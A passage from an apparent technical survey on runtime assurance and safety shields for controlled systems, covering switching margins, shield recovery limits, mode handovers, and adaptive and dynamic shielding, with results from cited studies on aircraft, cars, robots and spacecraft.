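Switching early is safe if the backup is sound, but it interrupts the task. The developers of Auto GCAS measured how much earlier than necessary a recovery could start before pilots found it a nuisance. They called this margin the time available, and defined it as zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then set a design criterion of 1.5 seconds and counted any automatic recovery that started with less time available as nuisance-free.

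The monitor's margin for error therefore cannot exceed 1.5 seconds. The F-16 over Arizona lost an average of more than 900 feet per second in its dive. At that rate, an aircraft descends about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, and that distance must cover errors in the map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted maneuver.

False alarms can lead pilots to switch the system off, which removes its protection altogether. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. Auto GCAS was required, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It must not start a recovery during aerial refueling or landing, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. With these exceptions, Auto GCAS does not offer the unconditional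 protection proved above, but they made pilots more willing to use it.

A monitor that looks further ahead does not always intervene more often. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors with horizons of one or two steps reacted too late, so they triggered frequent fallbacks and still failed to keep the mission feasible. On trips without faults, the false rejection rate rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The success rates on these trips were all multiples of about one sixth, which suggests very few runs per setting, so the improvement at eight steps may be due to chance.

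Giving the primary controller information from the safe one can also reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that an earlier design, Neural Simplex, did this for low-level control, and extends the cooperation to perception.

### Returning control

An unlatched system returns control to the primary controller as soon as the condition for switching no longer holds. If the primary controller then steers straight back toward the danger, control can pass back and forth every few steps, causing the jerky motion described earlier. This wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

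A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state or an operator approving the return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the backup releases control. Auto GCAS holds its maneuver only until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

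The drone's designers could have the backup take over at 15.5 meters from the wall and return control only when the drone has 5 meters more room than the switching condition requires. The extra distance makes the controllers switch less often. It isn't necessary for safety, because the monitor would let the primary controller continue only in a state that passes the check.

Latching also affects learning. The earlier convergence argument applies only if the agent observes which controller is active and anything else that determines when the backup will release control.

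Whether a backup controller should return control to the primary controller depends on the backup's purpose. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task themselves at lower performance. A reversionary controller makes sense if the primary controller has proved defective, but switching to one after a single bad command may reduce performance without improving safety.

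### A limit on how long the shield deviates

The safety proof does not guarantee that control will ever return to the original controller. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues addressed this with *k*-stabilizing shields, which may deviate from that controller for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation.

Besides the rules mentioned earlier, such as never showing green to both roads, their traffic light controller must have a phase in which both lights are red before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The shield can either keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. If the controller next gives only the highway a green light, the choice affects how long the shield has to deviate:

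| Step | Controller's output | If the shield first keeps the farm road green | If the shield first turns both lights red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both green | farm road green | both red |
| 2 | highway green | both red | highway green |
| 3 | highway green | highway green | highway green |

In the first case, the shield has to add a red phase at step 2, so it deviates twice. In the second, it deviates only once.

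The shield cannot determine which correct output should have replaced the wrong one, so it tracks both possibilities. When the controller gives the highway a green light at step 2, the shield infers that both lights should have been red at step 1, since the green light would otherwise be a second violation. The shield counts a second violation only if the output is inconsistent with every possibility it is tracking. If a second violation occurs during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to minimize its deviation.

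The limit *k* therefore assumes that the controller makes no further mistake while the shield recovers. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) gives a similar guarantee in real time. Its shields recover within *T* time units if there is only a single temporary fault, of a type the designers have modeled.

### When no limit exists

For some specifications, no finite *k* is possible. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) reports this in a case study of a surveillance drone that may fly only between directly connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps.

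An operator sends the drone to waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the planning software commands it to stay there. The shield overrides the command and sends the drone to waypoint 15. The planner, still treating the drone as if it were at 12, commands it to fly to 13. Waypoint 15 has no direct connection to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14 on the way. If the operator now orders it back to 12, the shield has to send it through 15 again. The drone can stay one step behind the plan indefinitely, and since this could happen after a single violation, no *k*-stabilizing shield exists.

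An admissible shield guarantees recovery within a finite number of steps whenever such a guarantee is possible. Otherwise, it chooses a deviation that ends as soon as possible for at least some future commands. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the operator tells it to wait at 13, the drone can catch up and the deviation ends. Admissible shields also allow for further errors during recovery.

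The shield enforces the safety specification whatever the operator and planner do, but it relies on some cooperation to return control. This is reasonable when the operator wants the drone to follow the plan, but it sets no upper limit on how long the drone may deviate from the plan.

### Learning when to switch

A safe switching rule can still leave the primary controller in charge for less time than safety allows. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to search for a better rule, together with reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can enter. The problem is naturally expressed as an MDP in which the learner chooses between the two controllers at each step and can earn a reward for every step with the primary controller in charge.

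Such a reward encourages late switching, and a penalty for violations would not reliably prevent it, for the reasons given at the start. An absolute guarantee requires restricting the learner to switching times that satisfy the condition derived above.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimizes the switching time without relying on the reward to ensure safety. Its objective compares the effects of recovering and of continuing under the current controller, and accounts for how abrupt the switch would be. The search covers only times when a certified recovery is still possible. It also excludes times after the system has left the certified region and happened to re-enter it.

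### Deadlines for a controller that is still adapting

A latched backup can also lock out a controller that would have recovered by itself. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) demonstrates this with a learned spacecraft controller that detects actuator faults during flight and adapts to them. In simulation, for faults within the range used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none, and the strongest classical adaptive method recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

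The spacecraft may turn the wrong way while its controller adapts to a fault. A shield that responds by latching into a safe hold can suppress the controller just as it is learning to correct the fault. Shojaei therefore gives the controller a deadline to recover and overrides it if it misses that deadline. The rest of the shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules, and the model checker Kind 2 verified the soundness of the shield's predictor.

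The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound from past examples. In its basic form, engineers record how long *n* comparable recoveries took and set the deadline at the

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th}$$

shortest time. A new recovery from the same distribution then meets the deadline with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 recorded recoveries and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. In Shojaei's tests, the certificate kept the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught cases in which it failed to recover.

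This probability applies only to faults like those in the recorded examples. For faults beyond the training range, even a retrained controller succeeded in only 57% to 67% of cases. A statistical deadline measures how long successful recoveries take, which may be longer than the system can safely wait. The backup must be able to recover the system at the deadline, so the override has to come before then if the switching condition requires it. A spacecraft turning slowly in empty space may be able to wait minutes, but the F-16 over Arizona had only seconds.

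## Operating modes, and why safety in each mode is not enough

When a backup controller takes over, a different program steers the system, but the physics and the safety specification stay the same. Other changes during operation alter what engineers used to compute the shield: the model, the safety specification or the set of available actions. An operating mode is a condition of the system in which all three stay fixed. A shield computed for one mode does not guarantee safety after a switch to another. Computing a correct shield for every mode is not enough either, because a switch can happen in a state that is safe in the old mode but from which no available actions can prevent a violation in the new one.

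### What a mode can change

Engineers compute a shield from a model of how the system responds to actions, a specification of what is unsafe, and a set of actions to choose from. Each kind of mode changes a different one of these inputs:

- A dynamics mode changes the model. With overheated brakes, the same command slows a car down less.
- A specification mode changes the specification. If a road crew closes a lane, driving there becomes a violation, although the car works as before.
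- An authority mode changes the set of available actions. If a driver switches an assistance system to "advise only", it can still display a warning but can no longer brake.

Each mode *m* has a transition function *T<sub>m</sub>*, a set of unsafe states *U<sub>m</sub>* and a set of actions *A<sub>m</sub>*. The backward algorithm described earlier uses these to compute a winning region *W<sub>m</sub>*.

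A single event can change all three inputs. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) examines a BMW system for highly automated driving, which the driver does not have to supervise constantly. After a component fails, the car drives with the remaining components, has to slow down, and prompts the driver to take over.

### A car whose brakes degrade

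In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 20 m/s toward an obstacle. Its brakes normally slow it by 8 m/s², but only by 4 m/s² when degraded. A car that brakes at rate *b* from speed *v* stops in *v*²/(2*b*) meters, so this one needs 25 meters with normal brakes and 50 meters with degraded ones.

Suppose the brakes degrade when the car is 30 meters from the obstacle. A moment earlier, it was in the winning region for normal brakes, with 5 meters to spare. Now it will hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can. Each shield is correct for its own mode. The shield for normal brakes allowed the car to come this close because it could still stop in time, while the shield for degraded brakes would have made it brake much earlier. The collision is unavoidable because the car was already outside the winning region for degraded brakes when the mode changed.

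The car could always keep 50 meters away at this speed, which is safe but restrictive. At 30 meters, for example, the speed limit would be 15.5 m/s instead of 21.9 m/s, even though the brakes might never degrade.

A warning reduces the distance. Suppose a temperature sensor reports the problem one second before the brakes degrade, and the car uses that second for full braking. It slows to 12 m/s over 16 meters and then needs another 18 meters with degraded brakes, or 34 meters in total. With *w* seconds of warning, up to 2.5, the required distance is

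$$d(w)=50-20w+4w^2.$$

The car that was 30 meters away would have needed about 1.4 seconds of warning, and it would have had to brake at once. If it gets one second of warning but waits half a second to brake, it needs 51 meters to stop instead of 34, because it first covers 10 meters at full speed.

### One game for all modes

Engineers can compute such distances by adding the mode to the state and solving one safety game. Each state becomes a pair (*s*, *m*). After every action, the environment chooses the next physical state and may also change the mode:

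$$T\big((s,m),a\big)=\{\,(R_{mm'}(s'),\,m'):\ s'\in T_m(s,a),\ m'\in F(s',m)\,\}.$$

*F*(*s*′, *m*) contains the current mode and every mode that a fault could cause at *s*′. The function *R<sub>mm′</sub>* describes any jump in the physical state when the system switches from *m* to *m*′, such as the sudden change in a robot's velocity when its foot hits the ground. If the mode stays the same, *R* leaves the physical state unchanged. A pair (*s*, *m*) is unsafe if *s* is in *U<sub>m</sub>*. In mode *m*, the agent chooses its actions from *A<sub>m</sub>*.

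The backward algorithm works on these pairs without modification. It produces a region *W*\*<sub>*m*</sub> for each mode, often smaller than the region *W<sub>m</sub>* computed for that mode alone. If the car's brakes can degrade at any moment, the 50-meter rule applies even with normal brakes, since they could degrade at the worst moment. If a one-second warning always comes first, "warned" is a third mode, and the rule for normal brakes becomes 34 meters.

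Computing *W<sub>m</sub>* for each mode separately and keeping the system where these regions overlap is not always enough. It works for the brakes, but in other systems the agent may be in the overlap and have no action that keeps it there. The joint game removes such states, and then any others that this leaves without a safe action.

Sometimes a supervisor, which may be a person or a program, orders the car to switch modes. If the shield can refuse or delay the order, the game should treat the switch as one more action to allow or block. If the shield can do neither, the game should assume that the order can come at the worst moment, like a fault. The shield may rely on a helpful switch, such as a change to a lower gear on a steep hill, only if the supervisor is certain to order it.

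Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, solve this kind of game for continuous motion with bounded disturbances. Their model has controlled switches, which the system may make at any time, and forced switches, which it must make on leaving the region where a mode applies. A jumping robot, for instance, controls when it takes off but has to land. Their filter first checks the proposed switch and then the proposed motor command, and changes either one only if it would lead to an unsafe state. They prove that the filter keeps the system in the safe set whatever controller it supervises. An earlier version of the framework, in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (2023), computes a value function for each mode simultaneously. It also notes that forced switches can represent adversarial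 or uncertain ones. A fault can therefore be modelled in the game as a forced switch.

A system with several modes can still have a single most permissive solution. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) models cars and trains as two-player games with continuous motion and discrete choices, and proves that there is a winning policy that allows the largest choice of actions.

The game needs a limit on faults. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) points out that an environment that can cause disturbances at will could use them to violate the specification. One remedy is to record in the state how many faults may still occur. If a second fault would halve the car's braking again, to 2 m/s², a shield that allows for one fault keeps a distance of 50 meters, and a shield that allows for two keeps 100. The limit also keeps the game small. Ten components that can each fail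 give 1,024 modes, but only 11 if at most one fails and 56 if at most two do. The guarantee ends with the first fault beyond the limit, so someone has to justify the number chosen.

### The handover condition

At a handover, one mode's shield gives way to another's. The handover is safe if the state immediately after the switch lies in the new mode's region:

$$R_{mm'}(s)\in W^*_{m'}.$$

This has to hold whatever disturbances occurred in the preceding step. Where it has to hold depends on what triggers the switch, as the table shows for the car at 20 m/s.

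| Switch | Example | Where the condition must hold | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault without warning | Brakes degrade suddenly | Wherever the fault can occur | 50 m at all times |
| Fault with one second's warning | Sensor reports overheating | At the end of the warning, wherever the warning came | 34 m at all times |
| Commanded switch | Driver selects an energy-saving mode with weaker brakes | Only where the switch takes place | 25 m normally, 50 m at the switch |
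| Forced switch at a known place | Car reaches a wet stretch of road | Where the new mode begins | 50 m where the wet stretch starts |

Commanded switches restrict the system least because the shield can postpone them. If the driver selects the energy-saving mode 40 meters from the obstacle, the shield can keep the normal brakes on until the car has slowed enough to switch safely. A switch to a mode with a larger region, such as the return to normal once the brakes have cooled, needs no check.

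The same condition applies when the specification changes or control passes to someone else. If a road crew closes the road 20 meters ahead of the car, the car cannot stop in time even with normal brakes, so the notice has to come earlier. If the system returns control to a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 meters before it begins to brake and needs 55 meters in total to stop, which is more than it needs after losing half its brakes.

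Control engineers impose similar rules on switches between safety proofs. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses several barrier functions for one system and switches between them when the current one leaves too few commands available. It allows a switch only in states that both functions accept. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (2021) covers systems with delays, such as a heating system with two modes. It requires each mode to keep the system inside that mode's safe set, and adds a separate condition for every switch.

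### Filters that ignore the next mode

Robot experiments in *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how much the handover condition matters. The tasks have two specification modes with the same dynamics. In the first, the robot has to reach a target without an accident. In the second, it also has to stay in the target for good. For example, a racing car has to overtake an opponent and then stay ahead, and a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25-centimeter gap and then stay on its feet.

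The filter works backwards from the end of the task. It first learns the target states from which the robot can safely stay in the target. In the first mode, the robot then aims only for those states and treats the rest of the target as forbidden. Within a mode, the filter lets the safety margin shrink only gradually. At a switch, it requires the new mode's margin to be zero or more, which is the handover condition.

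The researchers compared this with a filter that only avoids accidents and one that reaches the target safely but ignores what comes next. They ran each filter in 1,000 simulated races and 1,000 simulated jumps.

| Filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Jump episodes without a failure | Gap crossed and robot still safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids accidents only | 98.2% | 1.00 | 85.6% | 0.7% |
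| Also reaches the target | 56.8% | 3.59 | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Also stays in the target | 98.0% | 9.63 | 86.9% | 86.9% |

The second filter often got the robot across the gap, but in a state from which it could not land safely. In the races, it could bring the car just ahead of an opponent and then into a collision. The filter that only avoids accidents was about as safe as the full filter but usually kept the robot on its own side of the gap and the car behind its opponent.

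An adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons during the jumps, and even the full filter failed in 13% of them. The proof assumes exact safety values, while the experiments used neural networks that approximate them. The comparison therefore supports the handover condition but doesn't demonstrate an absolute guarantee. A real robot also made the jump with the full filter.

### What a guarantee across modes needs

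A guarantee that covers mode changes has five requirements:

- Each mode's region contains, for every state, at least one allowed action that keeps the system safe.
- Every possible handover satisfies the handover condition.
- Switches do not follow one another faster than the model assumes.
- The rule that determines the active mode is itself trustworthy.
- A fallback is available if a component fails or the system leaves the conditions the model covers.

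Solving the joint game shows that safe actions exist and that handovers are safe. The earlier proof that no violation occurs then applies with pairs of state and mode in place of states. The other requirements concern differences between the game and the real system.

Rapid switching is dangerous if each switch has a harmful effect that the model ignores. Suppose every change of mode interrupts braking for 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 meters in that time, so a safety margin that covers only one interruption is too small for five in a row. Engineers can require a minimum time between switches and add a timer to the state, as with the water-tank valve that had to keep each setting for three seconds. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* does the same for an industrial oil pump, which must stay off for two seconds once the agent turns it off.

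A designer can enforce a minimum time between commanded switches, but can only assume one for switches caused by faults. A minimum time also doesn't make incompatible modes compatible. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) bounds how far a system can stray from its planned path when its controller keeps changing which outputs it tracks. Longer intervals between switches reduce the disturbance from each switch, but they can't push the bound below a certain level if the modes' reference paths are incompatible.

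The BMW system shows what a trustworthy switching rule involves in practice. It has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, steering and brakes, and it has one normal mode and three fallback modes. The switching logic is spread over several control units. After a failure, it must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, and it must never switch the driving function off by mistake. Both requirements have the highest integrity level in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. Driving in a fallback mode needs only a lower level, because the car slows down, which limits the risk.

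Schmid and colleagues checked the logic with a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviors for violations. They had to restrict the combinations of failures to those the standard requires, split the task into parts and limit the length of the search. The check found faults that other analyses would have overlooked. If a second failure occurs while the car is in a fallback mode, the system can still be lost, so the car should not stay in that mode for long.

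### Shields for hybrid systems

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches. For these systems, tools can approximate the safety game by testing sample points in each cell of the state space. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* measures how reliable the resulting shields are.

In one example, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it from above, which works only while the ball is at least 4 meters high. At each bounce the ball reverses direction and loses between 3% and 15% of its speed. With 3.6 million cells and 16 sample points in each, computing the shield took 19 minutes. A method that bounds the ball's motion mathematically took 41 hours, but its shield is safe by construction. The researchers tested the faster shields with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent would seldom choose actions that the shields had to block. They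 found no violation in a million episodes, but they found an unsafe run when the cells were larger and had only four sample points each.

The guarantee is thus statistical. Sampling is most likely to miss rare transitions, such as a mode change that occurs only in a small corner of a cell. A million safe episodes are good evidence of safety for the simulated ball, whose behavior is the same in every episode, but weaker evidence for a system in which the dangerous switch is a rare fault.

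Larger cells can also make the game impossible to win. In an experiment with a voltage converter, the program sampled large cells at two points per dimension and found a shield that passed every test. With three or four points, it detected more transitions and classified even the starting state as unsafe. Dividing the space into smaller cells solved the problem.

### A spacecraft that chooses its own modes

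In some systems, the agent's only job is to choose the mode. In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) trained an agent to operate a simulated Earth-imaging satellite. Every three minutes, the agent chooses between charging the battery, taking images in one of two ways, and "momentum dumping", which slows the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. The battery must stay above 20% and the wheels below 80% of their maximum speed. Every action is a commanded switch, so the shield has to check whether the satellite will still have a safe mode to change to three minutes later.

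Earlier work by members of the same group used a safety model whose transition probabilities came from expert intuition, whereas Reed and colleagues derived them from simulation. They divided rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge into 100 states, and simulated each flight mode 10,000 times from each state. Shields based on a safety game "never produced a safe action" in this model, probably because each coarse state covers many orientations of the satellite, and in a game the environment may choose the worst one.

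The researchers therefore accepted a 5% risk and built three probabilistic shields. The simplest allows a mode if the next state is probably safe, even if no safe mode is available there. The second also treats states without a safe mode as unsafe and repeats this until the set of unsafe states stops changing, which applies a probabilistic version of the handover condition. The third computes the smallest achievable risk over a longer horizon, as described earlier.

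The task was to take five images in alternating imaging modes within three orbits. The table shows results for the second shield over 1,000 simulated missions. Intervention counts are averages per successful mission, out of 90 decisions.

| Training | Shield during the mission | Task completed | Safety violated | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | none | 92.7% | 55.3% | – |
| Task and safety | none | 90.9% | 11.7% | – |
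| Task only | yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 13.2 |
| Task and safety | yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 3.9 |
| Task only, under the shield | yes | 61.6% | 1.0% | 41.4 |
| Task and safety, under the shield | yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 47.1 |

Adding a shield after training cut violations to below 1%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. All three shields performed almost equally well. Reed and colleagues suspect that their safety model is so pessimistic that it hides the differences. Their experiment therefore can't show whether checking the next handover is worthwhile. The shields' probabilities also hold for the 100-state model rather than for the satellite itself.

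The agents trained under the shield did worst, which conflicts with the results in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, where such agents did best. The two studies used different kinds of shield. In the hybrid-systems study, the agent could choose only among safe actions during training. The satellite's shield replaced unsafe choices without penalizing the agent. This led to the credit problem described earlier, and the agent came to rely on the shield so heavily that it rejected about half of the agent's choices.

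### Modes that the shield cannot observe

The joint game assumes that the shield has access to the current mode. Otherwise, the shield has to choose actions that are safe in every mode the system might be in. For example, a car that cannot detect whether its brakes have degraded has to keep 50 meters away. The system can be less cautious only if it stays in states where the mode is known or infers the mode from its own behavior.

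Scannell, Ek and Richards (2023), in *Mode-constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes*, keep the system in one mode. Their simulated quadcopter has to fly to a target without entering an area where strong wind makes it hard to control. It does not know where this area begins, and no sensor reports when it is inside. From recorded flights, the program learns a model of the motion in each mode, together with the probability that each position belongs to the calm one. It plans a path on which

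$$\Pr(\text{calm mode at step } t)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\text{for every step } t.$$

At first, the program is uncertain about every place the quadcopter has not visited, so a strict limit confines the quadcopter to the area around the start. Even with a looser limit, a planner that only pursued the target got stuck at the edge of the windy area. Adding a reward for paths through places where the program lacked data solved this. The reward has to depend on missing data rather than ambiguity, because positions right at the edge remain ambiguous however often the quadcopter visits them, and it would keep returning there if ambiguity were rewarded.

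With δ at 0.2 or below, the quadcopter never solved the task. It succeeded with values from 0.3 to 0.5, although 0.5 only requires the calm mode to have a probability of at least 50%. Starting δ at 0.4 and gradually lowering it worked better than any fixed value and led to fewer violations.

This guarantee is much weaker than a joint game's. The planner applies δ to each step separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher than δ. The quadcopter also has to enter the windy area occasionally to learn where it begins. Scannell and colleagues suggest that external sensors could avoid this in some cases. A car's camera, for instance, might recognize a dangerous road surface before the car drives onto it. Staying in one mode also does not protect against a fault, which changes the mode wherever the system is.

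Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) infer the hidden conditions instead in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*. Their simulated robots must reach targets, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while obeying a safety rule, such as avoiding obstacles. Gravity, mass, friction, inertia and damping vary between episodes, and the robots cannot observe them. A set of neural networks, trained in advance, represents typical ways of moving. During operation, the program finds the weighted combination of networks that best fits the latest observations, which requires only a small calculation and no retraining.

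Far from any hazard, the shield lets the agent act freely. Otherwise it samples several actions from the agent's policy, predicts the next state for each and computes

$$\text{score}(a)=\nu(\text{predicted next state})-2L\,\Gamma_t.$$

The function ν measures the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and *L* limits how fast this margin can change. Γ<sub>*t*</sub> is a bound on the prediction error, and the program keeps adjusting this bound to recent errors. The shield picks one of the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no sampled action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score, which may be unsafe.

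The researchers tested the robots with physical conditions outside the training range and with additional obstacles. Combined with a training method that favors safe actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values of the hidden conditions. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. Kwon, Lamp and Feng later applied the same idea to diabetes treatment in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to recommend insulin doses and meals on one simulated patient per group, then shielded it with a personalized blood-sugar model when it treated the other patients.

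The theorem for the adaptive shield limits only the long-run average rate of violations, to

$$\delta+\bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its bound, and ε̄ covers the cases in which the shield does not find a safe action. The safety bound still permits an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps when δ is 2%, as in the experiments, and ε̄ is zero. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. The shield also looks only one or two steps ahead, so it could let a fast car get too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

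*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), offers more than Kwon and colleagues' method because its guarantee covers whole runs, but it depends on an expert's equations and bounds. Kwon and colleagues need only recorded data, but the hidden conditions in their tests changed only between episodes, so the results don't show how well their shield would work if a car's brakes degraded halfway through a drive.

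## Changing the safety requirement while the system runs

When parts of a safety specification can change independently, the system can have a very large number of modes. If officials can close any combination of ten zones over a city to drones, a drone could face 1,024 specifications, and a joint game would need a copy of every physical state for each one. The drone learns which specification applies only during the flight, when computing a shield from scratch may take too long.

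*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, by Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), addresses this problem. Designers list atomic requirements in advance, such as "stay out of zone 3". At any moment, the drone has to satisfy some combination of them, but that combination becomes known only during operation. The method does part of the computation beforehand and the rest once the combination is known.

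### Intersecting shields and removing dead ends

Before operation, engineers solve one safety game for each atomic requirement *i*. This gives a winning region *W<sub>i</sub>* and a list of allowed actions for each state. Ten zones require ten games, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of zones. If zones 3 and 7 are closed during the flight, the program keeps only the states in both winning regions and only the actions on both lists.

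This intersection can leave the system stuck. Corsi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of seven states, *a* to *g*, and two actions. One requirement forbids *g* and the other forbids *f*. In state *e*, one action leads to *f* and the other to *g*, so each requirement alone allows one action, but together they allow none. A fixed-wing drone would have the same problem in a narrow canyon that forks. If zone 3 covers the left branch and zone 7 the right, the drone has a way out when one zone is closed, but not when both are.

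The program therefore removes every state in which no action remains and works backwards from there, as in an ordinary safety game. Starting from *K*<sub>0</sub> = *W*<sub>3</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>7</sub>, it computes

$$K_{i+1}=\{\,s\in K_i:\ T(s,a)\subseteq K_i\ \text{ for some } a\in \text{allowed}_3(s)\cap\text{allowed}_7(s)\,\}.$$

In the canyon, this first removes the fork, then the stretch before it, and so on back to the entrance, so the resulting shield never lets the drone enter.

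Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the maximally permissive shield for the combined requirement, the same one that a computation from scratch would produce. Any controller that satisfies both requirements and never gets stuck also satisfies each requirement separately. Since each atomic shield is maximally permissive, both shields allow everything this controller does, and so does their intersection. Conversely, any controller that stays within the intersection and never gets stuck satisfies both requirements. Removing the dead ends leaves the largest such controller.

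Combining the shields is faster than starting again because the atomic shields have already excluded many actions, which leaves the program fewer transitions to check. Each round therefore takes less time, and the program usually needs fewer rounds.

The shield is exact only for a finite model. For a robot that moves continuously, the program has to divide positions and headings into a grid. The shield is still safe, but it is maximally permissive only with respect to the grid, and it may find no safe action where one exists. A finer grid reduces both problems.

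### Handover in unknown terrain

A shield can be correct for the new requirement and still fail the handover condition. Corsi and colleagues solve this for a robot that explores unknown terrain with fixed obstacles. The robot can observe only a square around itself, which the program divides into cells. Avoiding each cell is one atomic requirement, so the program can represent any arrangement of obstacles in the square as a combination of these requirements. Positions are relative to the robot, so the same atomic shields work anywhere on the map.

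Everything outside the square counts as unsafe. The program includes an artificial fence around the square in each atomic requirement, so every shield must be able to keep the robot inside indefinitely, for instance by stopping or driving in circles.

As the robot moves, the square moves too and may reveal an obstacle that leaves the new shield with no safe action at the robot's position. The robot then continues under the old shield. This is safe because the old shield kept the robot away from all the ground it could not observe, the only place a fixed obstacle could newly appear. The program tries again at each step and switches when the robot's state lies in the new shield's region. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot never hits an obstacle and always has an allowed action if a shield exists at the starting point.

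The proof fails if an obstacle can appear inside the area that the robot has already observed. For example, a pedestrian can walk into it, or officials can close a zone while a drone is inside. The old shield then no longer protects the system, so the system cannot delay the handover to the new one.

The method also makes the robot behave as though a wall stood at the edge of its view. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and can see only 10 meters in fog could drive at no more than √(2 × 8 × 10) ≈ 12.6 m/s, even if the road is clear for kilometers. This limit is sensible in fog, but it greatly slows a robot with a short-range sensor in open terrain.

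### Tests on a simulated robot

The simulated robot has a position and a heading, and its controller sets a forward speed and a turning rate. Disturbances push it slightly off course at every step. A controller trained by reinforcement learning steers the robot to its targets and can access the whole map, while the shield receives only the visible square, which extends one unit of length from the robot in each direction. Corsi and colleagues generated 70 random navigation tasks and tested three grids. The table shows the time needed before operation.

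| Width of a position cell | Building the model | Computing the atomic shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Preparing a shield for every combination would have been impossible, because even the coarsest grid has 400 position cells, which gives 2<sup>400</sup> combinations.

During operation, combining the shields took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average. This was almost always faster than computing a new shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. The safety rate was 100%, as the proof guarantees when the simulation matches the model, so the computing times are more informative.

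Those times are still long for a robot that chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds. At its top speed of 0.4 units per second, it would travel 0.8 units during a two-second computation, which is most of the way to the edge of its view. The handover proof suggests that the robot could follow the old shield until the new one is ready, since the old one remains valid as long as the obstacles don't move. Slow computation would then delay the robot without making it less safe.

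The robot sometimes got stuck before reaching its target. The shield replaces an unsafe command with the nearest allowed one, which may not help with the task. The robot can stop or reverse immediately, so the tests provide little evidence about vehicles with long stopping distances.

### Adding goals and removing failed actions

The intersection method works only if each requirement has a single most permissive shield, so it does not extend to liveness. The STARs shield also covers liveness. Its strategy template, which lists unsafe actions, co-live actions and groups of required actions, can change during operation.

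When a new objective arrives, the program computes a template for that objective alone and merges its lists with the existing ones. It then checks for conflicting states, where every action, or every required action in a group, is now unsafe or co-live. If it finds none, the merged template is ready to use. Otherwise, it adds the requirement that the system eventually stop visiting those states, and recomputes the templates.

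The merged template is always correct, but the program can miss a solution. In an example adapted from Anand and colleagues, a robot must either keep returning to a depot or eventually stay at its base for good. The template for this objective requires trips to the depot, although staying at the base would also be enough. A second objective forbids the robot from visiting the depot infinitely often. Staying at the base satisfies both objectives, but the merged template contains a conflict, so the program reports that no solution exists.

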